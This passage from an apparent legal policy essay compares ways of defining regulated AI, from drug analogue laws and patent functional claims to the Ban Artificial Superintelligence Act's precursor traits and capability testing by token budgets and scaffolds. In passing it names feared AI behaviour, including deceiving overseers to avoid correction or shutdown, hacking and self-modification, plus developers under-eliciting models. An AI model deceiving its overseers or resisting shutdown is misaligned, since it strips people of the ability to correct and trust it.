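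The DEA went back to listing these drugs one at a time. DEA's *Public Safety Advisory* (2026) reports that the agency has found 22 nitazenes since 2020 and that 21 are now in Schedule I. It acknowledges that new ones tend to appear when regulators put pressure on existing ones. In July 2026 a House committee approved a bill to ban nitazenes as a class, according to Ripon Advance's *Three Latta measures pass Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026).

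China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. The Center for Forensic Science Research and Education, a US laboratory group, found that detections of nitazenes then fell while those of another opioid family, the orphines, rose (CFSRE (2026)). The Colombo Plan's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), an alert from an intergovernmental body in Asia, describes the orphines as a replacement.

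How far the bans caused these shifts is uncertain. David Zhu, who led the nitazene study, told the journalist Hannah Harris Green that the 2018 order created a "regulatory vacuum" for nitazenes (Green 2026, *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses*). But the first orphine reached European drug markets around 2019, years before the Chinese ban of July 2025. Green dates the first American deaths linked to orphines to the same month as that ban, too early for it to have caused them unless makers had prepared for it. Price, policing and demand also changed over these years. Most of the trade never depended on a gap in the law. In fiscal year 2024, US courts sentenced 3,639 people for trafficking fentanyl itself and 348 for trafficking its analogues.

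The pattern is still what one would expect from the legal definitions. The Analogue Act and the class order both start from the structure of a known drug, so they cover drugs with similar structures but miss a structurally different drug with the same effect. An AI law that covered only models built like today's leading ones would likewise miss a model with the same abilities but a different design.

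### Britain bans an effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, which took effect on 26 May 2016, defines the drugs it bans by what they do. According to the Home Office (2018), it created a blanket ban on producing, distributing, selling or supplying psychoactive substances for human consumption. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of 'legal highs'?* explains that the ban applies whatever the drug's structure and however little harm it does. This would cover many everyday products, so the Act exempts things such as medicines, tobacco and caffeine. Parliament still had to write a list, but listing familiar products to exempt is easier than listing drugs that nobody has invented.

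The Act required an official review after 30 months, and the Home Office published it in November 2018. The review found that high-street shops, the Act's main target, had largely stopped selling "legal highs" openly. According to a summary by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, use had also fallen considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. However, street dealers had taken over some of the supply, new substances kept appearing, and use of synthetic cannabinoids (laboratory-made imitations of cannabis) remained high among homeless people and prisoners. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures* reports that the drugs had become stronger and more expensive, and that Britain was still one of Europe's leading sellers of them on the dark web.

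Changing the molecule no longer made a drug legal to sell, so sellers who stayed in business had to break the law openly, which is a problem of enforcement rather than definition. A large AI company is much more like the high-street shop than the street dealer because it has an address, staff and investors, and it would probably comply. An anonymous group that downloads a model's weights and retrains them would not comply.

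### Rules about purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a catch-all ban that depends on purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and held in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Diplomats call this the general-purpose criterion. The treaty also has schedules of named chemicals, but they mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. Chlorine is on no schedule because factories and waterworks need it, yet using it as a weapon is illegal. The treaty's members added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules only after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, but using them as a weapon was already a breach.

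A gap in the convention's list therefore weakens monitoring but does not make a new poison lawful. The purpose criterion would suit a ban on misusing AI. It fits duties on developers less well, because a company that builds a chatbot has an ordinary commercial purpose, and lawmakers worry about what the model can do whatever its purpose. With chemicals, quantity helps an inspector judge purpose, since a hospital does not need tonnes of poison, but a single copy of a model's weights is equally useful to an honest buyer and a criminal.

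US tax law has a rule against arrangements that satisfy the wording of the tax code but serve only to reduce tax. Courts developed this rule, the economic substance doctrine, from *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), in which a taxpayer had followed the statute's steps for a corporate reorganisation purely to reduce tax. Congress wrote the doctrine into the code in 2010. A transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts, which gives taxpayers who are unsure a reason to tell the tax authority.

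An AI law could copy this by telling regulators to ignore any arrangement whose only real purpose is to keep a training run below a threshold. That would cover two sister companies that each do half of a run, but not drift, because developers have ordinary commercial reasons for distillation, heavier reinforcement learning and more efficient training.

### Why a regulator has more room than a prosecutor

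The Supreme Court said in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences of imprecision are less severe. It also tolerates more in economic regulation, since businesses can be expected to read the rules in advance and can often ask the agency what they mean. A regulator can answer a developer's questions before a model is trained, publish its answers and change its approach, whereas a defendant like Forbes gets an answer only at trial.

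In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Gorsuch objected to judging civil laws less strictly for vagueness than criminal ones, because civil penalties, which can include losing a home or a livelihood, are often harsher. An order to withdraw a leading model could cost its developer more than any fine, so a court might review a vague AI law strictly even if it carried no prison terms. But California's SB 53 carries only civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, so a similarity clause there would start out less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than the Analogue Act, which is a criminal law. Critics object more forcefully to the vagueness of bills that would outlaw superintelligence.

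### Drafting a similarity clause for AI

A direct copy of the Analogue Act might read:

*"Covered model" also includes any model substantially similar to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.*

Whatever "similar" means, the clause compares a new model with any model above the threshold, so the weakest of those models sets the standard. If a developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a mediocre model, every small company with an equally mediocre model would be covered. The earlier version of California's SB 1047 avoided this by comparing models with what more than 10²⁶ operations could achieve in 2024. Naming one reference model would be simpler still, and a regulator could run it and the new model on the same tests.

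The drafter then has to choose what to compare.

| "Similar" in | What the clause would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design and size | A near-copy of the reference model, even a weak one | A smaller or differently built model with the same abilities |
| Origin | Models fine-tuned or distilled from the reference model | A model that somebody trained independently with better methods |
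| Dangerous abilities | Any model that matches the reference model, however built | A model whose abilities the tests fail to bring out |

Similarity of design is the weakest choice. It raises the same problem as *Forbes*, since experts would disagree about which parts to compare, and it is a poor guide to danger. Requiring similarity in both design and ability, as the courts do for drugs, would only give developers another element to avoid.

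Origin is easier to prove for models than for drugs. A developer's records show which model's weights or outputs went into training, if the regulator can see them. New York's deleted distillation clause relied on origin, and restoring it would give developers clear notice. An origin test can only be a supplement, though, because it doesn't cover capabilities that developers reach independently.

Similarity of dangerous abilities covers the most, and it avoids the coffee problem as long as the clause names the dangerous tasks. A general comparison of ability would sweep in good chatbots that are no help to a weapon maker. A margin is also necessary. Suppose the reference model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks and a new model solves 52. If the tasks are a random sample and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

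√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or about seven percentage points. The eight-point gap could easily be chance, so the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. A prosecutor would lose that case, but a regulator could win it if the statute told the developer to show that its model was meaningfully weaker, as import law required Apple to show that its redesigned watch did not infringe.

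Juries are a poor choice to decide similarity, since they would repeat the Analogue Act's inconsistent results and would do so years after the model's release. An agency can decide once, publish its reasons and apply the same tests to the next developer, with a court to review its findings. A better version of the clause would therefore read:

*"Covered model" also includes any model that the agency finds, using published tests, to perform about as well as the reference model, or better, at a listed dangerous task. A developer that has reason to expect such a finding must ask the agency before release.*

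The second sentence deals with timing, because copies of the weights cannot be recalled if the finding comes after the developer has published them. It also brings back some of the vagueness, because lawyers could disagree about what "reason to expect" means. That vagueness would be tolerable if the penalties were civil and the agency answered quickly, but not if violators faced prison.

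## Functional definitions: naming what a system can do

A functional definition covers any system that can do a stated thing, regardless of how it was built. It takes the approach of an equivalence clause that compares a new model with a reference model at a dangerous task, but applies it to the whole law. If an engineer swaps one part for another and the system keeps the ability, the law still covers it.

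Patent owners long ago tried to define inventions by function, claiming a result instead of the machine that produces it. US judges have mostly refused to allow this, partly because an inventor should not own more than they invented, and partly because the public has to know where the claim's boundary is. Only the second reason carries over to AI law, because a regulator does not own the capabilities it defines.

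### Claims to a result

Most of the eight claims in Samuel Morse's telegraph patent covered particular machinery or the code of dots and spaces. In the eighth, Morse declined to be limited to the machinery and claimed the use of electric current, "however developed", to mark or print characters at any distance. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854), Chief Justice Taney held that claim invalid because a later inventor might find a simpler and cheaper way of writing at a distance with electricity, using nothing that Morse had described, and still need Morse's permission. Morse kept the other claims, and the Court found that Henry O'Reilly's rival telegraph infringed them.

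Even a claim to a result can be too narrow if it names the wrong result. Morse's eighth claim named printing as the result, so a change of machinery would not have avoided it. But a telegraph whose operator listens to the clicks prints nothing, and within a few years many American operators were taking messages by ear.

*Halliburton v. Walker* (1946) concerned a device for measuring the distance down an oil well to the fluid. The operator sent a pressure wave down the well and worked out the distance by counting echoes from the tubing's couplings, which were spaced at known intervals. Walker had added a tuned pipe that made these echoes stand out, but the patent claimed any "means" of tuning the receiver to them. Halliburton did the same job with an electrical filter. Justice Black, writing for the Court, objected that there might be "many other devices beyond our present information or indeed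 our imagination" that would fit the claim, and held it invalid. Although this breadth was a defect in a patent, covering methods nobody has yet imagined would be close to the purpose of a law on dangerous AI.

Congress answered *Halliburton* in the Patent Act of 1952, in what is now section 112(f). An owner may describe an element as a means for performing a function, but the element then covers only the structure that the patent describes and its equivalents. If a claim requires "means for fastening" and the patent describes a nail, the claim covers nails and perhaps screws, but not every way of holding two boards together. The Federal Circuit also requires the equivalent to have existed when the patent issued, so functional wording gives an owner little protection against new technology.

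Some patent owners tried to keep the breadth by avoiding the word "means". The claims in *Williamson v. Citrix* (2015), about software for online classrooms, required a "distributed learning control module". The Federal Circuit treated "module" as a substitute for "means" and held those claims invalid because the patent disclosed no algorithm to serve as the module's structure.

*Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) brought the issue back to the Supreme Court. Amgen had developed antibodies that block PCSK9, a protein that reduces the body's ability to clear "bad" cholesterol from the blood. Its patents gave the exact sequences of 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that binds to certain spots on PCSK9 and blocks it, possibly millions. Sanofi's drug had a different sequence, but Sanofi conceded that it fell within the claims. Justice Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, held the claims invalid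 because Amgen had not taught others how to make the whole class. For the antibodies beyond those 26, he wrote, the patents offered little more than "two research assignments".

The functional wording in *Halliburton* covered an electrical filter, and in *Amgen* it covered an unlisted antibody. The patent owners lost only because the judges found the claims invalid. For someone drafting a statute, these cases are fairly good evidence that a functional definition still applies when the design changes.

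### Owning too much and learning too late

Taney and Gorsuch objected to what the inventor would own. A patent rewards someone for teaching the public something new, and an inventor who claims every way to reach a result is also rewarded for ways that other people have yet to find. That objection does not apply to a legislature, which receives no such reward. The law of murder covers every method of killing, including methods nobody has thought of, and a defendant cannot object that the legislature did not invent the method used.

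Any law needs to give people notice of what it covers. Black called functional claims an "overhanging threat" to other inventors, and some of that threat comes from unclear wording. A programmer could not have told from "distributed learning control module" what to avoid. Amgen's claims were fairly clear. A laboratory could test whether a new antibody bound to the listed spots and blocked the protein, but only after making it.

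An AI developer is in the same position as the laboratory, with much more money at stake, because nobody can test a model's abilities until training has produced them. The developer can therefore find out too late that its model meets a functional definition, even if the definition is perfectly clear. Better wording does not solve this problem, so a law has to deal with it separately, for instance by making duties depend on what a developer could reasonably forecast, or by requiring checks at intervals during training.

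The 1952 compromise would be a poor model if copied directly. If a law covered models that can help make a weapon and are "built as described in the annex, or equivalent", developers would again have a list of elements to work around. But Congress was right to want the functional words tied to something concrete. A patent ties them to the described machine, and an AI law could tie them to a published set of tasks, which a developer could try on its own model before a regulator does.

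### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both definitions are purely functional. The bill's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations belongs to a separate pause on "advanced" systems, which would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

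The bill also bans systems well short of superintelligence if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to the magazine Reason, no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system showing even one such trait, and deployment includes use inside the company. The bill lists six traits. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe these among them:

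- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development;
- hacking into computers;
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The class is wider than the list, since the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence.

If the definition is read like a patent, each listed trait is an independent claim, and a developer has to avoid all of them. The phrase "could lead to" works like Morse's eighth claim. Writing good software, remembering earlier work or learning from a few examples could each lead to superintelligence, so the phrase might cover nearly any improvement in AI. A court that found the phrase too vague for a criminal law could strike it and keep the listed traits, much as the Supreme Court kept Morse's other claims.

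The definition seems to have changed shortly before the bill was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that accompanied their September 3 announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. News reports of the introduced bill describe only a system that exceeds human performance. The difference could be large in practice, because a system that equals people at most kinds of work would fall under the earlier wording but not the later one. Its developer would therefore have a strong incentive to claim that it only matches human performance.

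A test of "most domains or tasks" also depends on how a regulator counts tasks. Suppose a regulator lists 60 tasks, one of them translation, and a system beats people at 28, including translation. That is 47%, so the system is not superintelligent. Now suppose the regulator counts each direction of translation between ten languages as a separate task, which makes 90 tasks, and the system beats people at all of them. The same system then beats people at 117 of 149 tasks, or 79%, and meets the definition. The definition also leaves open whether "human" means an average person or the best specialist, and AI could reach those two levels years apart.

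### Whether the bill bans models already in use

Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, argued that the bill would outlaw leading companies' current models. The strongest evidence is that the bill's sponsors, in their September press release, described current models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the traits the bill bans.

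The research organisation METR has supplied some evidence on the second trait. Schlangen cites its early-November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Without AI, the rate would therefore have been less than 1.5 times the old one, so AI made progress at least a third faster than it would otherwise have been. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a third is "greatly".

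Schlangen replies that "automate" needs no adverb, so a model that automates research is covered regardless of how much it speeds up the work. But coverage depends on how much of the research a system must automate. If it must automate the whole process of AI research, no current model qualifies, and the trait would apply only when a ban might be too late. If automating part of the process is enough, the ban would cover software from the late 2010s that searched automatically for better neural-network designs. Reason also notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the bill, undefined. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, but a narrower bill would still need to specify how much automation is too much.

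The sponsors might accept that the bill covers current models, because they consider those models dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes the bill's aim as stopping the building of "machines humans cannot control". Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, letting them build more advanced products would be irresponsible, and he compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. An OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, similarly said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

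On that view, a definition that leaves out today's leading models would be under-inclusive. But Casar also told reporters, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. If one trait is enough to ban a system and deceiving humans is a trait, few general-purpose chatbots would seem to remain legal, since almost any of them can write a convincing lie on request. A poker program that bluffs also deceives humans. The sponsors may expect the new department to sort out such cases, but the ban applies to the traits, and a prosecutor would not need to show that a particular system was dangerous.

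The penalties add to the difficulty. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reason objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. It is a sensible standard for abilities that appear only after training, because it also covers developers who choose not to test. But it is much harsher when the forbidden trait is unclear. A developer can be reckless about whether a model will help design a pathogen, but it is difficult to say what recklessness would mean for a phrase like "could lead to".

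Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause. But he objected to the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) on the day it was announced, three weeks before it was introduced. He called a permanent, unilateral ban on superhuman AI research too broad and "naive about the complexities in benchmarking", and feared that authoritarians could game the rules. The task-counting example above gives some support to this worry, because whoever writes the list of tasks has a lot of control over the result.

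Marcus preferred a formula from Anthony Aguirre, which would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems they can reasonably expect to be "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. Developers could build anything more capable only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control it. This is still a functional definition, but it relies on the developer's forecast and includes a margin, so it deals with late notice better than the bill does. Its weakness is that the threshold is tied to the "current" frontier, so if other countries keep advancing that frontier, developers could build increasingly capable systems without scrutiny.

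### British and European definitions

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines the AI systems it would restrict by what they can do, without comparing them with human intelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in 2026 as a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition, which covers systems that can cause serious damage to national security through a capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill would also provide for monitoring and limiting precursors, with new criminal offences.

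The British definition has two linked elements, damage to security and power over human authorities. A system that outperformed every scientist but could not resist or bypass officials would fall outside it, so it would restrict beneficial research much less than the American "most domains or tasks". It would also cover a narrow system, such as one that could only disable the networks a ministry runs on, which the American comparison with human cognition would miss. Under the bill, the capability would be harder to prove, because nobody can safely let a system try to neutralise a government. A regulator would have to infer it from smaller signs, so much would depend on how the law defines precursors.

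The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of tasks a model can do without more training, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

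| Definition | Yardstick | What happens as AI improves | Consequence of being covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493, superintelligence | Human performance in most domains or tasks, or ability to destroy or disempower humanity | The boundary stays put and more systems cross it | Ban |
| S. 5493, precursors | Any one trait that could lead to superintelligence | More systems cross it | Ban |
| UK bill | Power over human authorities that could seriously damage national security | More systems cross it | Ban |
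| EU AI Act | The most advanced general-purpose models | The boundary rises with the leading models | Evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports |

The EU definition can't become outdated in the way a compute threshold does, because its standard rises with the leading models. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when somebody releases a better one. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026, it could still do so in 2028, when it might be far behind the frontier and, on a strict reading of the definition, no longer have high-impact capabilities. The EU definition therefore suits duties meant for the leading developers. Lawmakers worried about one particular danger need a fixed standard, as in the British bill.

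### Hernández and the nuclear comparison

A year before these bills, the lawyer Katalina Hernández (2025) argued in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that their kind of definition would not work. Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that equals people across most kinds of thinking, defined it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernández argued that such a rule can't operate until the harm has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it.

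Hernández notes that other laws apply earlier. The EU's data protection regulation lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if it never intended a breach, and US export law punishes unlicensed supply of restricted software regardless of intent. Vague wording may do little damage in ordinary criminal law, where society can survive a court's mistake. But Hernández expects an AGI ban to follow the EU AI Act and rely mostly on fines. Hernández thinks companies would then treat the ban like tax law, obeying its letter while still getting perhaps 80% of what it was meant to stop. The remedy would be strict liability for concrete precursors, which Hernández illustrates with autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception.

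Read literally, a ban on AI that "could" cause extinction applies to a system before anyone uses it. But a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the system might destroy humanity, using only arguments and partial tests. The second part of the American definition has this problem. The sponsors' list of precursors is roughly the kind of solution Hernández wanted, although several of the traits are far from concrete and the phrase "could lead to" brings back the rule that Hernández rejected.

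Hernández models precision on nuclear arms control, with its zero-yield test limit, its "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 of highly enriched uranium, and its limit on delivery systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These figures are less like bans than Hernández suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses its quantities mainly to plan inspections, and the missile figure comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among exporting countries. The test ban treaty has never entered into force.

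India and Russia also designed around the missile figure. They developed the BrahMos cruise missile with a stated range of about 290 kilometres, just under the limit, and extended it after India joined the regime in 2016. When a limit is precise, a developer knows exactly where to stop. The H20, for example, had a processing score of 2,368 against a threshold of 2,400. Hernández expects lawyers to find a way around compute limits, but they could use the same approach with precise capability thresholds. If a law covered models that solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks, someone would build a model that solved 48%.

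Such a model would be a little weaker, and this is the best argument for Hernández's position. If the tests are sound, a developer can get under a capability threshold only by giving up some of the capability, but a better algorithm is enough to get under a compute threshold. The nuclear figures work as proxies, and are more stable than either threshold, because the physics does not change. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1945, when the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold each year.

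### Which changes a functional definition withstands

The earlier example of a functional definition was a model that can substantially help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. The table applies that definition to the changes that defeated or strained one based on transformers, parameters and text. This makes the large assumption that tests can reliably detect the ability.

| Change | Covered if the law names a "model"? | Covered if the law names a "system"? |
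|---|---|---|
| State-space layers replace attention | Yes | Yes |
| Diffusion instead of word-by-word writing | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation into a small model | Yes, if the small model keeps the ability | Yes, on the same condition |
| Better algorithms that need less training compute | Yes | Yes |
| Several models under one scaffold | No, if none has the ability alone | Yes |
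| Training split between unrelated firms | Yes, once somebody finishes the model | Yes |

A functional definition applies however a model is built or trained. A distilled model escapes it only by losing the dangerous ability, which is the outcome the law is meant to produce. Splitting the training between firms doesn't avoid the definition either, because it sets no training threshold that each firm's share could fall below. A legislature still has to decide which firm must comply. S. 5493 avoids the gap in the patent rule on divided infringement by covering anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a banned system.

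A functional definition still has to name the thing that has the ability, so several models working under one scaffold can fall outside it. Apple's watch left the scope of Masimo's patent when the calculation moved to a phone, because the patent required a single "user-worn device". A law about models would have the same weakness if a planning model, a chemistry model and a search tool were dangerous only together. The EU's definition applies to models, although the Commission may consider a model's tools when it designates one. Applying the definition to a "system" instead closes most of the gap, but it can put the legal duty on a customer who connects products from three suppliers, none of them dangerous alone.

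The American comparison with human performance leaves a further gap because it requires breadth. A company could sell separate systems for mathematics, hacking and biology, each better than any specialist in its field but not better than people in most domains. Adding a router that sent each question to the right system would probably combine them into one, but the company could leave the routing to its customers. The precursor list covers this case for the abilities it names. For other abilities, breadth works like an extra element in a patent claim, because a developer can avoid the definition by leaving it out.

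Developers can also suppress an ability without removing it. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out, and someone with its weights could retrain it to do so. If a definition covered only what a system "displays", people could dispute whether it included such a model. Biden's executive order and the sponsors' September 3 summary both addressed this by including systems that someone could easily modify to show the ability. That creates more uncertainty for developers, who have to predict what other people could do with the model.

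### What a functional definition covers by mistake

A functional definition ignores how a system is designed, so it will also cover harmless systems that share the dangerous ability. Many abilities that lawmakers fear are useful in ordinary work. A program that finds unknown flaws in software helps the company that wants to fix them as much as it helps a thief. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed that their drug-discovery software could also propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules, including known nerve agents. A rule about "uplift" to chemical weapons might cover that software, even though it would fall far below a compute threshold.

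A drafter can reduce these mistakes by requiring a minimum amount of help. "Substantially help" is a start, but the law should also specify what the help is compared with, because even a textbook or search engine helps a would-be poisoner a little. If the definition covers only systems that add significantly to what a non-expert could do with books, search engines and other freely available tools, it leaves out most chatbots that repeat published chemistry. But it may also leave out a dangerous model. Once somebody publishes the weights of a capable model, that model is one of the freely available tools, and the next one may add little to it. Comparing with the tools available on a fixed date avoids this, as the earlier version of California's SB 1047 did by referring to models of 2024.

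The harsher a law's consequences, the fewer harmless systems it should cover. If a drug company only has to run a set of tests and report the results, it loses some time. The EU can define AI systems very broadly because it imposes no duties on most of them. Under S. 5493, the same drug company might have to destroy its software, and a university that had downloaded a copy could be breaking the law by possessing it. A law with penalties that severe needs a much narrower list of functions, each describing a task that someone can test. "Deceiving humans" is too broad, but deceiving a system's overseers in order to avoid correction or shutdown is closer to what the sponsors fear.

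## Proving a capability: how the test decides what is covered

A functional definition leaves a developer's lawyer few words to argue about, so the argument moves to measurement. Somebody has to run the model on a set of tasks and decide from the results whether it "can" do what the law names. Patent courts are familiar with such disputes because many claims contain a number, and that number can depend on how it was measured.

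### A number without a method

Teva sells Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, and sued several companies that wanted to sell generic versions. One of its patent claims covered a way of making the active ingredient, copolymer-1, with a molecular weight of about 5 to 9 kilodaltons. Copolymer-1 is a mixture of chains of different lengths, so its molecular weight has to be some kind of average. The chemists in the case used three different averages. In *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. v. Sandoz, Inc.* (2015), the Federal Circuit could not tell from the patent which one Teva meant.

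The choice can decide whether a product infringes. Suppose a sample contains ten chains with a total weight of 72 kilodaltons: five of 4 kilodaltons, four of 8 and one of 20.

| Average | Calculation | Result | Within 5 to 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number average | 72 ÷ 10 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Weight average, in which heavier chains count for more | (5 × 4² + 4 × 8² + 1 × 20²) ÷ 72 | 10.2 | No |
| Peak average, the weight at the top of the instrument's curve | Chains of 8 make up the largest share of the material | 8 | Yes |

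In a later case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, a defendant likewise argued that one polymer could satisfy a claim and fail it at the same time.

The trial judge in Teva's case had chosen the peak average because a chemist can read it directly from the curve. But according to the law firm Finnegan's *Last Month at the Federal Circuit*, Teva told the patent office in one application that it meant the peak average and in a related one that it meant the weight average. Teva's expert admitted that the term had no default meaning. The Federal Circuit held the claim invalid in June 2015 under the reasonable-certainty rule from *Nautilus*.

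Two months earlier, the same court had upheld the heart-rate monitor claim from *Nautilus*, although the claim did not say how far apart the electrodes should be. It did require them to make the muscle signals cancel almost to zero, and anyone could check that on the finished device. The Supreme Court's opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, mentions a laboratory technician who built a working monitor in two hours using the patent's drawings, a wooden dowel, wire, foil and glue. A drafter can leave a number for the reader to find by experiment, as long as everyone who runs the experiment gets the same answer.

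Some of Teva's other claims survived because they were about the actual weights of the molecules in the mixture, not an average. The National Law Review explains that the result therefore did not depend on a method of calculation. AI evaluators face a similar choice. "The model completed this exercise" is a fact about one run, whereas a benchmark score or an estimate of the longest task a model can handle is a summary that changes with the method.

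If a patent claim fails for lack of a test method, the owner loses it and competitors can ignore it. A statute that bans a model able to "hack into computers", without saying how to test for that ability, might survive in court, but the rule of lenity would favour the developer if the penalties were criminal. An agency could also specify a test by regulation, if the legislature gave it the power.

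### How much the model may spend

Evaluators usually stop a run after a set number of tokens, which limits the inference compute a model can use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of this limit in *More compute, more capability*. It found that no model it tested could complete "The Last Ones", an exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

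The same thing happened on shorter hacking tasks, about 8% of which models solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. The longer a task would take a person, the more tokens a model needs, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and in hacking those are probably the ones lawmakers fear most. A larger budget helps less when a model can't check its own work. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

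A model that completes the exercise has the ability, but one that fails with a budget of 2.5 million tokens may still succeed with more. AISI now tests models at several budgets and looks for the point where a larger budget stops helping.

The law also has to define "can". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR runs each task six times. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in six tries with probability

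1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

The model has a less than 0.2% chance of succeeding in at least five of the six attempts. An employer wants reliability, but someone trying to break into a hospital's network needs only one success, so a safety law should usually count the best attempt.

### The setup around the model

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to draw out a model's best performance. Before the real test, METR's staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose and adjust a scaffold and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They keep these tasks separate from the test so that they don't tune the scaffold to it. Afterwards, people check the runs for cheating and for models that ran out of tokens. The process takes at least a week or two. An evaluator who skips it will probably record a lower score, which gives a developer a reason to skip it when testing its own model to see whether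 a law applies.

The scaffold alone can move a score by tens of points. The ARC Prize foundation uses its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, to study how models explore and plan. Its standard scaffold is the same for every company's model and keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. A second scaffold uses the memory features that the developer designed for its own model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold and 99.9% on OpenAI's. Testing on OpenAI's scaffold also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

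ARC Prize's *Results* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% on the adapted scaffold. It scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. If a law covered every model that scored at least 80% on such a test, it would cover GPT-6.2 Astra if it specified the adapted scaffold, but not if it specified the standard one.

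Changing the test setup can even reverse the ranking of two models. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after every action, while Anthropic's Opus 5 scored about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI put its model ahead by running it through its own software, and argued that every benchmark measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it uses one setup so that comparisons are fair. A regulator deciding which company is ahead needs the common scaffold, but one asking what a model could do for a customer needs the best scaffold a customer can get. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately and labels them.

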